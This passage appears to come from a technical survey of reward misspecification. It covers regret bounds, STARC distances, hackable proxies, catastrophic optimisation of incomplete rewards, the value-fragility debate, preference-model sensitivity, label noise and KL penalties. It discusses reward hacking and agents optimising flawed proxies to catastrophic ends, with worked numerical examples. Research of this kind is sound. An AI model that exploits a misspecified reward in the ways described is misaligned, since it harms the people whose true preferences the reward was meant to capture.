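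They also proved a lower bound. For another constant L, there are always two policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, or treats as equal, and whose true reward differs by at least L · (highest J − lowest J) · d. So when the distance is large, using the proxy to choose between some pair of policies can lose real reward, although training may never encounter that pair. EPIC has no such lower bound, because it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

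Gleave and colleagues noted that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is always random, every policy gets the same reward, so even optimizing the opposite reward causes no regret. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by defining STARC for one environment at a time.

The result has a geometric explanation. A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and optimising it means going as far as possible in that direction. Regret depends on the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward, and every STARC distance is equivalent to this angle up to constant factors.

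Those constants can be large. For example, a policy might make a single choice among a million responses whose true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, using a proxy that overrates the worst response by 10. If STARC measures size and distance by the square root of the sum of squares, d is only about 0.05. The policy that maximizes the proxy still loses the entire range of true reward, so U must be at least 20, and it grows with the square root of the number of responses. If STARC uses the largest absolute value instead, U is 2 for a single choice, however many responses there are. But d is then a rescaled uniform error, so it is no easier to measure than the uniform error itself.

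Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances, including many variants, on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. A different norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. This is a clear improvement, but the environments were small enough for exact calculation.

The researchers also tested the distance on a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate it from samples. They compared the original reward with a version that differed only by potential shaping, so the correct distance was 0. The estimate was about 0.90, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the original. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but a developer could not have used them to certify that a reward was nearly correct.

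### Proxies that can never mislead

A developer might want assurance that raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward, which is stronger than a limit on regret. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy *unhackable*. A proxy is *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, because no choice scores higher than another under this proxy and lower under the true reward.

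Following an unhackable proxy can still lose true reward. A robot that follows the second proxy has no reason to clean the kitchen, so it may earn only 2 of the available 3. The definition rules out a proxy that reverses the designer's ranking of two policies, but it allows one that gives equal value to policies the designer values differently.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of policies includes all random mixtures, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. For example, suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy is right except that it gives the middle one 0.51. A policy that always gives the middle response earns 0.5 under the true reward and 0.51 under the proxy. A policy that gives the best response 50.5% of the time and the worst one otherwise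 earns 0.505 under both, so it is better under the true reward but worse under the proxy. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the problem, because these sets still contain small ranges of mixtures.

In this example, however, the reversal lowers true reward by only 0.005. The theorem shows that nearly every imperfect proxy ranks some policies wrongly, but not that the mistakes are large. If the uniform error is at most ε, two policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order can differ in true reward by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and suggest counting only reversals that exceed some threshold. They also note that a hackable proxy may not lead to hacking in practice, since training may never reach the policies it misranks.

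Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a less demanding definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition ignores harmless reversals and covers only cases where full optimisation would leave the designers worse off than before. The one-in-a-million proxy is hackable despite its correlation of 0.999, because its optimal policy earns no true reward.

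### Omitted features and powerful optimisers

A proxy can also leave out something the designers value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the agent's reward depends on only some of them, and resources are limited. They identify conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes the person worse off than at the start, with no limit on how much worse.

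For example, suppose an agent divides 10 units of a resource between two goods, a and b, for a person who values the result at ln(a) + ln(b). An equal division is worth about 3.2. If the proxy rewards only a, the agent keeps moving resources from b to a. When b reaches 0.01, the value is about −2.3, and it falls without limit as b approaches zero.

The theorem depends on such conditions. According to Skalse, Howe and colleagues, it applies when extra units of a good bring less and less benefit and the opportunity cost of producing them rises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can benefit when their assumptions are relaxed, for example by updating the proxy at regular intervals. The error is also not small everywhere, since in the example it equals ln(b), which is modest near the starting point but unbounded where the agent ends up.

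Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider how much information a proxy reward must contain to be safe for a highly capable agent to maximise. The agent in their model knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, which depends only on outcomes. They compare two kinds of uninformed behaviour: a robot controlled by a random neural network, which probably falls over and does little harm, and a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward, which might rearrange the whole world. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots.

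They prove that a proxy that keeps average performance above the threshold must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two weighted coin tosses, one with a probability equal to the safety threshold and the other with a probability close to the value of optimising a random reward. Intuitively, the designer has to identify a safe outcome, and then many alternatives in case the first ones prove unattainable.

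The strength of the result depends on the values assumed. With a threshold of 0.5, a second probability of 0.001 and a p of one in a billion, D is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion for a coding agent because they suppose that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

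The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning the reward of one reveals nothing about the others. Real preferences are not independent, and reward models are useful only because judgements about some responses carry over to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, where every outcome in a group has the same reward and rewards are independent between groups. Then p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p may remain tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if a capable agent can nearly always reach some broad groups, p is close to 1 and the required information falls to a few bits. The case for catastrophe therefore depends on how far human preferences generalise, which the theorem assumes without proof.

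The result is compatible with the 2ε/(1 − γ) bound. A proxy with a small uniform error would be safe even for an extremely capable agent, but if rewards are independent, the proxy would have to contain accurate information about an enormous number of outcomes. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that designers can obtain such a proxy. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent's optimisation is limited enough.

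*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, argues that regret is the wrong measure of catastrophe, because a policy can fall short of the best one and still do good. It proposes comparing performance with two other values. The *baseline value* is what the outcome would be worth if nobody deployed the agent, and the *orthogonal value* is what a course of events unrelated to human preferences would be worth. In the paper's grid example, these are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half the value people would have had without it. A guarantee of at least 98 out of 100 is reassuring if the baseline value is 60, but less so if it is 99.

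### Is value fragile?

The same disagreement appears in a less mathematical debate about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance of human morals. His examples remove one component of human values and keep the rest. If boredom were removed, for instance, the preferred future might repeat one otherwise perfect moment for ever.

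Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that these examples are weak evidence about small errors, because removing a component sets its weight to zero, which is a large change. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but AI systems trained on many photographs rarely do. Grace suggests that leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, made by someone writing down values from memory, and that systems trained on plenty of data may make smaller mistakes.

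Grace adds that human values differ between people, and that one person might reach different conclusions after reflecting at different times. A future shaped by an AI system whose values fell within this range need not be worse than one shaped by another human. Grace says nobody knows how close to human values is close enough. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares regard changes in values among humanity's non-AI descendants as minor. But if any small change destroyed nearly all value, ordinary cultural change would threaten the future too.

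The two sides have different errors in mind. Suppose the value of a future is 0.5 × joy + 0.5 × satisfaction, with both measured from 0 to 1. If an AI system uses weights of 0.51 and 0.49, its error is at most 0.01 for any future, and even perfect optimisation loses at most 0.02 of true value. Grace is right about this kind of error, which is close to one of Grace's examples, a system that values satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy.

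Now suppose the true value is joy × variety, but the system's reward includes only joy. Nearly all the lives in its training data contain some variety, so the reward may predict human judgements well. But a future of endless joyful repetition gets a reward of 1 and has a true value of 0. As in Yudkowsky's similar example, the loss is total, here because the components multiply. If they were added with equal weights, leaving out variety could lose at most half of the value. The claim that one missing component destroys almost everything therefore depends on an assumption about how values combine, as well as a large error on some possible futures.

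Grace's evidence from faces concerns average error. A face generator produces samples like those it learned from, and Grace mentions once seeing a sample with a face of "neon green goo". One such failure in a great many samples hardly matters. Large errors matter far more when an optimiser searches all possible images for the one that a learned face detector scores highest, because any such error in the detector can then determine the result. Whether learned values are safe to optimise depends on the size of their worst errors and on how far the search goes beyond the training data.

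Grace also doubts that AI systems will search so relentlessly. If strongly optimising slightly wrong goals causes trouble, users have a reason to prefer systems that pursue goals in familiar ways. Such a system could run a household or a company's social media without looking for strange new ways to reach its goal, so it would stay closer to the situations in its training data.

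## How do errors in preference data become errors in the reward?

The limits on regret take the error in the reward as given. When the reward comes from human comparisons, its error depends on the mistakes in those comparisons and on the calculation that turns them into scores. The calculation can magnify a small mistake when people nearly all agree, because a small change in the share of people who prefer one option then causes a large change in the scores.

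### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability p of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Solving for the rewards gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

The right-hand side is the *log-odds* of preferring A. When the rewards are equal, p is 0.5. A difference of 1 gives a p of about 0.73, and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99.

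Liu and colleagues explain that developers often build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. Training then adjusts the network to maximise the probability that the formula gives to the choices people made. If many people have compared the same two answers and nothing else constrains the scores, the best fit reproduces each answer's share of the votes exactly.

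The slope of the reward difference with respect to the preference probability p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5, about 101 at 0.99 and about 1,001 at 0.999. Raising p from 0.500 to 0.509 increases the reward difference by only 0.04, while raising it from 0.990 to 0.999 increases the difference by about 2.3, from 4.6 to 6.9.

A small error in one preference probability can also change the predicted preference between answers that nobody has compared. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.99 and B to C with probability 0.01. The reward differences are 4.6 and −4.6, so A and C have equal rewards and the model predicts a preference of 0.50 between them. If the first probability is 0.999 instead, A's reward is 2.3 higher than C's and the predicted preference for A becomes 0.91.

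Even when every preference probability in the data is nearly correct, the fitted reward can have large errors. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.999 for A over B and 0.99 for C over B, so that people would choose A over C 91% of the time. If the data put the probability for A over B at 0.98, the fitted reward ranks C above A. A policy that maximises this reward chooses C and loses 2.3 in true reward, although the preference data were off by less than 0.02.

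### Which preference models are sensitive

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that the problem extends beyond the Bradley–Terry formula to every model in which preference depends only on the difference in scores, through a smooth, symmetric curve that rises from 0 to 1. For any M, however large, there are preferences at which the predicted probability of A over C changes more than M times as fast as that of A over B. This happens because the curve flattens near 0 and 1, so a tiny change in probability there corresponds to a large change in score. If A and C are nearly tied, they are on the steep part of the curve, where that change in score shifts the predicted probability much more.

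In the three-answer case, the Bradley–Terry model initially magnifies a change about 25 times. This requires two strong, opposing preferences, with A nearly always beating B and B nearly always losing to C. By Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, magnification exceeds 2 for about 7.4% of all combinations of the two probabilities, and exceeds 10 for about 0.3%. These shares are a poor guide to real data, in which some combinations are much more common than others. Safety data probably contain many cases with high magnification, because nearly everyone rejects a plainly harmful answer.

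The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of three or more answers. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that it has smaller sensitive regions and suggest collecting longer rankings, although these cost more. The improvement applies to the predicted probability of a whole ranking, but the scores still depend on logarithms of probability ratios, so they remain sensitive when one ordering almost never occurs.

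To see whether trained language models behave similarly, the researchers generated artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons, and the researchers varied how often the second beat the third from 0% to 100%, in steps of 5 points. No data compared the first with the third. The model's preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data, but some of the large swings occurred outside the regions that are sensitive according to the theory. The steps were also too coarse to test the theory closely, because most of the predicted jump falls between the first two settings. Under the formula, the first animal's chance of beating the third is 0 when the second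 never beats the third, and 0.84 when the second does so 5% of the time.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The Bradley–Terry model is a simple theory of how people choose. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses similar theories to infer a reward from a person's actions, such as how they drive a car, instead of from comparisons. It often assumes *Boltzmann rationality*, which means that people choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they choose better actions more often. For a choice between two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Every such theory is at least slightly wrong, because real people are short-sighted, misjudge risks and hold false beliefs.

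Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how wrong the assumed model of a person's behaviour can be before the inferred reward is far from the true one, as measured by a STARC distance. For the Boltzmann-rational model, they prove that the inferred reward is sure to be close to the true one if and only if the person always behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward close to the true one.

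Small departures from the theory can break this condition. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour varies continuously with the reward, the inferred reward may not be even moderately accurate, however small the error in the observed policy. For example, someone who chooses A 50.1% of the time slightly prefers A, but an observer who records 49.9% infers the opposite preference. STARC distances ignore the size of a reward, so the true and inferred rewards are as far apart as possible by that measure. In this environment, though, the mistake does almost no harm in absolute terms, unlike the errors that arise near probabilities of 0 and 1.

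A second result is that if the observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the inferred reward can be at a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true reward, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The error comes from potential shaping, which cannot be detected from behaviour, so an algorithm that assumes γ = 0.98 may add 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for any Φ. If the person's discount factor is 0.99, these additions do not quite cancel and leave −0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the inferred reward includes a spurious penalty of 10 for entering it. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a wrong model of how actions change the environment. By contrast, a wrong assumption about how noisily a Boltzmann-rational person chooses is harmless because it only rescales the reward.

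Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a negative theorem. When actions are continuous, an adversary can construct a hypothetical person who acts arbitrarily close to the assumed model of human behaviour in every state, but whose data lead to a large error in the inferred reward. The adversary does this by raising the probability of exactly the actions in the dataset, which Hong et al. consider unlikely in practice.

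Their positive theorem describes the reward by a list of parameters θ and compares the true values θ* with the inferred values θ̃:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour).

The guarantee requires that a single reward fits the data best and that behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in θ, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. In the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature with respect to the reward difference is p(1 − p). If probabilities can range from 0.01 to 0.99, c is at most 0.0099 and the factor 2/c is at least 202, compared with 8 for evenly balanced choices. The guarantee is therefore weaker when probabilities can be close to 0 or 1, where the Bradley–Terry reward difference changes steeply with probability.

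Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. In one test, they trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed behaviour approached that of the imitation policy, the error in the inferred reward shrank. But the only unknown part of the reward was the position of the landing pad, a single number, so the inferred reward could not differ from the true one by potential shaping.

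The two papers disagree about a wrong discount factor largely because Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real applications, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. A designer who knows that the reward depends on a few features can expect more stability, provided those features include everything that matters.

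Better theories of human behaviour help even when they are imperfect. *Human Irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality led to very poor inferences. In many cases, assuming the right kind of irrationality gave much better results, even when its assumed strength was wrong. Learning both a person's biases and their goals from the same behaviour is harder. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a preference for simple explanations always leaves degenerate solutions to this problem.

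### How fitting limits extreme rewards

Extreme probabilities are hard to measure with finite data. If A truly beats B 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance that B wins none of 100 comparisons, in which case the best-fitting reward difference is infinite. If B wins once, the best-fitting difference is 4.6, and if B wins twice, it is 3.9. Liu and colleagues show that the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that A wins, so near-certain choices provide little information about the size of the reward difference. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the reward difference is about 0.06 at p = 0.5 and 0.32 at p = 0.99.

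Preference datasets often contain just one comparison of each pair, so every pair looks unanimous. The reward model's scores still stay finite, partly because one network has to fit all the pairs and partly because training is short. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a gradient of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives to the recorded preference. This gradient falls to 0.01 when the scores differ by 4.6, and to 0.001 when they differ by 6.9. A penalty on large scores limits them further.

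*Label smoothing* explicitly limits the reward differences by treating every label as wrong with probability q. The model then fits q + (1 − 2q)p instead of p. With q = 0.1, targets of 0.99 and 0.999 become 0.892 and 0.899, and the reward differences are 2.11 and 2.19. If the developer smooths both comparisons in the three-answer case, the predicted preference for A over C rises from 0.50 to only 0.52 instead of 0.91.

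The drawback of smoothing is that the reward can no longer represent strong preferences. With q = 0.1, a dangerous answer's reward is never more than 2.2 below that of the alternative in a direct comparison, however many people reject it. Xu and Kankanhalli describe this as a basic trade-off. They suggest that strong preferences may be worth the loss of robustness in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, but not in a general-purpose model.

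*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another remedy, a version of DPO that subtracts the expected contribution of wrong labels, assuming a known error rate q. The correction divides by 1 − 2q, so it fails at q = 0.5, when labels carry no information. It also brings back the steepness that smoothing removes. At q = 0.1, observed shares of 0.892 and 0.899 again produce reward differences of 4.6 and 6.9, so a slight error in the shares or in q can change the reward difference greatly.

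Both remedies appear to help when labels are noisy. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), standard DPO's accuracy fell rapidly as the share of wrong labels rose, while smoothed and corrected versions were moderately resilient. A method that estimated a separate error probability for each comparison did best.

### How much label noise matters

Estimates of the noise in real preference data vary widely. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) lists estimates from 15% to 42% for public datasets, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most annotation noise at 5–20%. Noise is hard to estimate partly because it is hard to decide what counts as an error. If half of the annotators strongly prefer A and the other half B, the fitted reward scores the two answers equally, even though no annotator made a mistake or was indifferent.

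In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on 160,800 comparisons from a public dataset, with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed at random. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa, a network with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for the larger Gemma-2-2B.

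The smoothing formula helps explain this pattern, because random reversals change the observed shares as smoothing does. They move every share towards 0.5 but not past it, so each pair keeps its order while the gap shrinks. The formula predicts that weak preferences lose half their gap when 25% of labels are reversed, and strong ones at a lower percentage. Wu's two figures lie on either side of 25%.

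Random labelling errors can reverse the order of two answers that nobody compared directly, because they shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose A's reward is 4.6 higher than B's, and a chain of three comparisons, each with a gap of 1.4, puts C 4.2 above B. A is then 0.4 ahead of C. If 10% of labels are wrong, A's lead over B shrinks to 2.1 but C's shrinks only to 3.2, so C overtakes A.

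Accuracy on a standard benchmark also declines gradually as more labels are randomised. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on graded comparisons, in which annotators also indicate how much better one answer is. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them randomised and 75.7% with half randomised. A random label is often right by chance, so for simple two-way choices, randomising half the labels would reverse only about a quarter of them.

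Real errors are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that annotators disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward signal almost disappeared, but it stayed mostly intact when he reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. A network can probably overcome a wrong label on a clear case by learning from many similar pairs, although the slope formula might suggest that large-gap errors do more harm.

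Noise on close pairs is much less harmful if it is random. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model as the true reward and drew noisy labels from its Bradley–Terry probabilities, so 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. Most errors of this kind fall on nearly tied pairs, but the better answer is still preferred more often than not, so the errors average out. Wu's procedure reversed every close pair, which consistently trained the network to prefer the worse answer in those pairs.

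Aouad and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with independent rewards, that the gain in true reward from M comparisons grows no faster than √(ln M), and that suitable data achieve this rate with or without Bradley–Terry noise. Their trained reward models followed the predicted curve closely in both cases. This growth is slow. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best amount of optimisation, which a developer cannot do.

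Wu tested how label errors affect a policy that relies on the resulting rewards. Each reward model selected the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and a model trained on the original labels scored the selected response. The benefit of selection shrank as more labels were reversed and vanished at 50%. Yet every reward model's own scores for the selected responses rose with the number of candidates, even when half of its training labels were reversed. The scoring model was trained on the same dataset, so the test measures the harm from the added errors but not from mistakes already in the data.

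Annotators may not notice such errors either. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of responses and then, in 200 trials, showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to object in 91% of trials, and many justified the choice they had not made. This suggests that asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor check, but not that 91% of labels are wrong, since the original choices may have been sound. Systematic errors can also come from software. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed for months after release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

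## Does a KL penalty make behaviour change smoothly with the reward?

Without a KL penalty, the best policy jumps from one answer to another where the two tie for the highest reward. With a KL penalty of any positive weight β, the best policy changes continuously with the reward. It changes faster when β is smaller, and many recent training recipes set β so low that a tiny error in the reward can still reverse which of two answers the policy is more likely to give.

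### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the objective with the KL penalty is

J(π) = average of r̂(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over responses y drawn from π. If β is positive and the rewards have an upper limit, exactly one policy achieves the maximum:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z.

The numerator is a response's reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z is the sum of the numerator over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

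Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r̂(y) = β ln(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into J gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π_β and negative otherwise, so π_β is the only optimum. The identity also applies to a model that cannot represent π_β exactly, in which case the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_β).

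*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior belief about which responses are good, the factor exp(r̂/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the updated belief. Halving β has the same effect as counting the evidence twice, so a small β counts any error in the reward many times over.

### How far an error can move the policy

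GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two responses under the optimal policy. Z cancels, which leaves

ln( π_β(y₁)/π_β(y₂) ) = ln( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + (r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))/β.

If no reward changes by more than ε, the difference between two rewards changes by at most 2ε, so the odds between the two responses change by at most a factor of exp(2ε/β). The same limit applies to the odds of any set of responses against all the others. A given change in odds moves a probability furthest when the probability crosses one half. Even then it moves by no more than

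ε/(2β),

which is therefore a limit on the total variation distance between the two optimal policies. It holds when the reward is a single score for the whole response. In the language of Lipschitz continuity, the constant is 1/(2β).

In the earlier example, answers A and B have true rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, and the proxy overrates B by 0.02. Suppose the reference policy gives them equal probabilities.

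| β | Probability of A under the true reward | Probability of A under the proxy | Change | ε/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | 10 |

For the larger values of β, the limit is about twice the actual change, because only B's reward is wrong. Adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change the policy, so overrating B by 0.02 has the same effect as overrating B by 0.01 and underrating A by 0.01. With ε = 0.01, the limit almost equals the actual change.

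Even at β = 0.001, the policy changes continuously. As the error on B grows from 0.008 to 0.012, the probability of A falls from 0.88 to 0.12. But a developer who cannot measure rewards to the third decimal place could not distinguish this gradual change from a jump. The limit is uninformative once ε reaches 2β, because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

For rare behaviour, the limit on odds is much tighter than the limit on total variation distance. Suppose a policy answers a prompt harmfully 0.1% of the time, and its developers retrain it from the same reference policy with a reward that differs from the original by at most 0.01. At β = 0.1, the total variation limit allows the harmful rate to reach 5.1%, while the odds limit allows only about 0.12%. At β = 0.001, the odds could rise by a factor of almost 500 million, so neither limit rules out a policy that almost always answers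 harmfully.

Dymetman's identity also gives a limit on how much the error can worsen the trained policy. If we score each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty, the policy trained on the proxy scores below the best one by β times the KL divergence between them, which is at most ε²/(2β). Halving the error cuts this limit to a quarter, whereas the limit for training without a penalty, 2ε, only halves. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the limit is 0.0005 with the penalty and 0.02 without it. When ε is more than four times β, the limit with the penalty is the larger of the two.

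### Entropy bonuses and the price of smoothness

Xu proves a similar result for agents that collect rewards over many steps. Xu analyses *entropy regularisation*, which adds a bonus of α times the policy's entropy in each state. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, so for a finite list of actions the bonus works like a KL penalty whose reference policy chooses uniformly at random.

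The bonus replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth approximation, α ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α). An error of ε in the reward still changes the values by at most ε/(1 − γ). The optimal policy now gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), and this step divides the change by 2α. In every state, the policy therefore moves by a total variation distance of at most

ε / (2α(1 − γ)).

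With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the constant is 500, so a reward error of 0.001 could move half of the probability in a state to different actions.

The penalty makes behaviour more stable, but it also means the policy keeps choosing inferior actions some of the time. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1, when the proxy is correct, the average true reward is 0.9953 with the penalty and 1.00 without it, a loss of about 0.005. When the proxy overrates B, the average is 0.9948 with the penalty and 0.99 without it, a gain of about the same size.

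The penalised policy's reward can fall short of the highest available by up to β ln(1/q), where q is the reference probability of the best response. If q is one in a million, the shortfall is at most about 1.4 at β = 0.1 and 0.014 at β = 0.001. For text, the limit is far higher with a uniform reference, which makes the penalty equivalent to an entropy bonus. With 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses and a bonus weight of α = 0.1, the limit is about 115, because the bonus favours spreading probability over all strings of tokens and nearly all of them are gibberish. A language model is a better reference because it already puts most of its probability on readable text.

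Xu writes that entropy regularisation in practice makes the policy less deterministic, and that the policy may keep some probability on subtly false statements if the reward barely penalises them. Xu adds that the KL penalty breaks ties between equally rewarded policies by favouring the one closest to the original model.

### The penalty as protection against an adversary

The limits on total variation distance compare two policies trained on different rewards. Other theoretical results address how much reward a single trained policy will receive if the reward it was trained on turns out to be wrong.

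*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that a policy trained with a convex penalty is also optimal for a second reward with no penalty. An imaginary adversary chooses this second reward to make the best achievable score as low as possible, but is penalised for departing from the original reward. With an entropy bonus, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially as it lowers rewards.

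Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which alterations the penalty protects against. Let the adversary subtract Δr(y) from the reward of each response, where a negative Δr raises the reward. For a KL penalty, the protected alterations are those that satisfy

average of exp(Δr(y)/β) ≤ 1,

where the average runs over responses from the reference policy. For every such alteration, the policy's average altered reward is at least J(π), its original score minus the penalty. If the original reward is the proxy and the altered one is the true reward, Δr is the proxy's error. The penalised proxy score is then a floor under the true reward. The floor holds for any policy, so training does not have to reach the optimum.

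Under this condition, the adversary must compensate for each cut by raising rewards elsewhere. With two equally likely answers, A and B, and β = 0.1, it must raise B's reward by at least 0.105 to cut A's by 0.05. It cannot cut A's reward by more than 0.069, however much it raises B's. At β = 0.001, the largest possible cut is 0.0007.

For a given policy, the most damaging alteration is

Δr(y) = β ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) ),

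which takes reward away from the responses that training has made more likely. If A and B originally score 1.00 and 0.99 and β is 0.1, the adversary lowers A by about 0.0049 and raises B by about 0.0051. Both then score 0.9951, which is exactly the value of J, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the same pattern in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. A stronger penalty protects against larger alterations, but it also lowers the floor.

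Two penalties that produce the same policy can give different floors. An entropy bonus produces the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, but its condition leaves out the reference probabilities and becomes Σ exp(Δr/β) ≤ 1. With two or more actions, even an unaltered reward fails this test, since each action contributes 1 to the sum. As Brekelmans and colleagues point out, the resulting guarantee covers only increases in reward, and it had led earlier researchers to conclude that stronger regularisation might make policies less robust, a paradox that disappears with the KL form.

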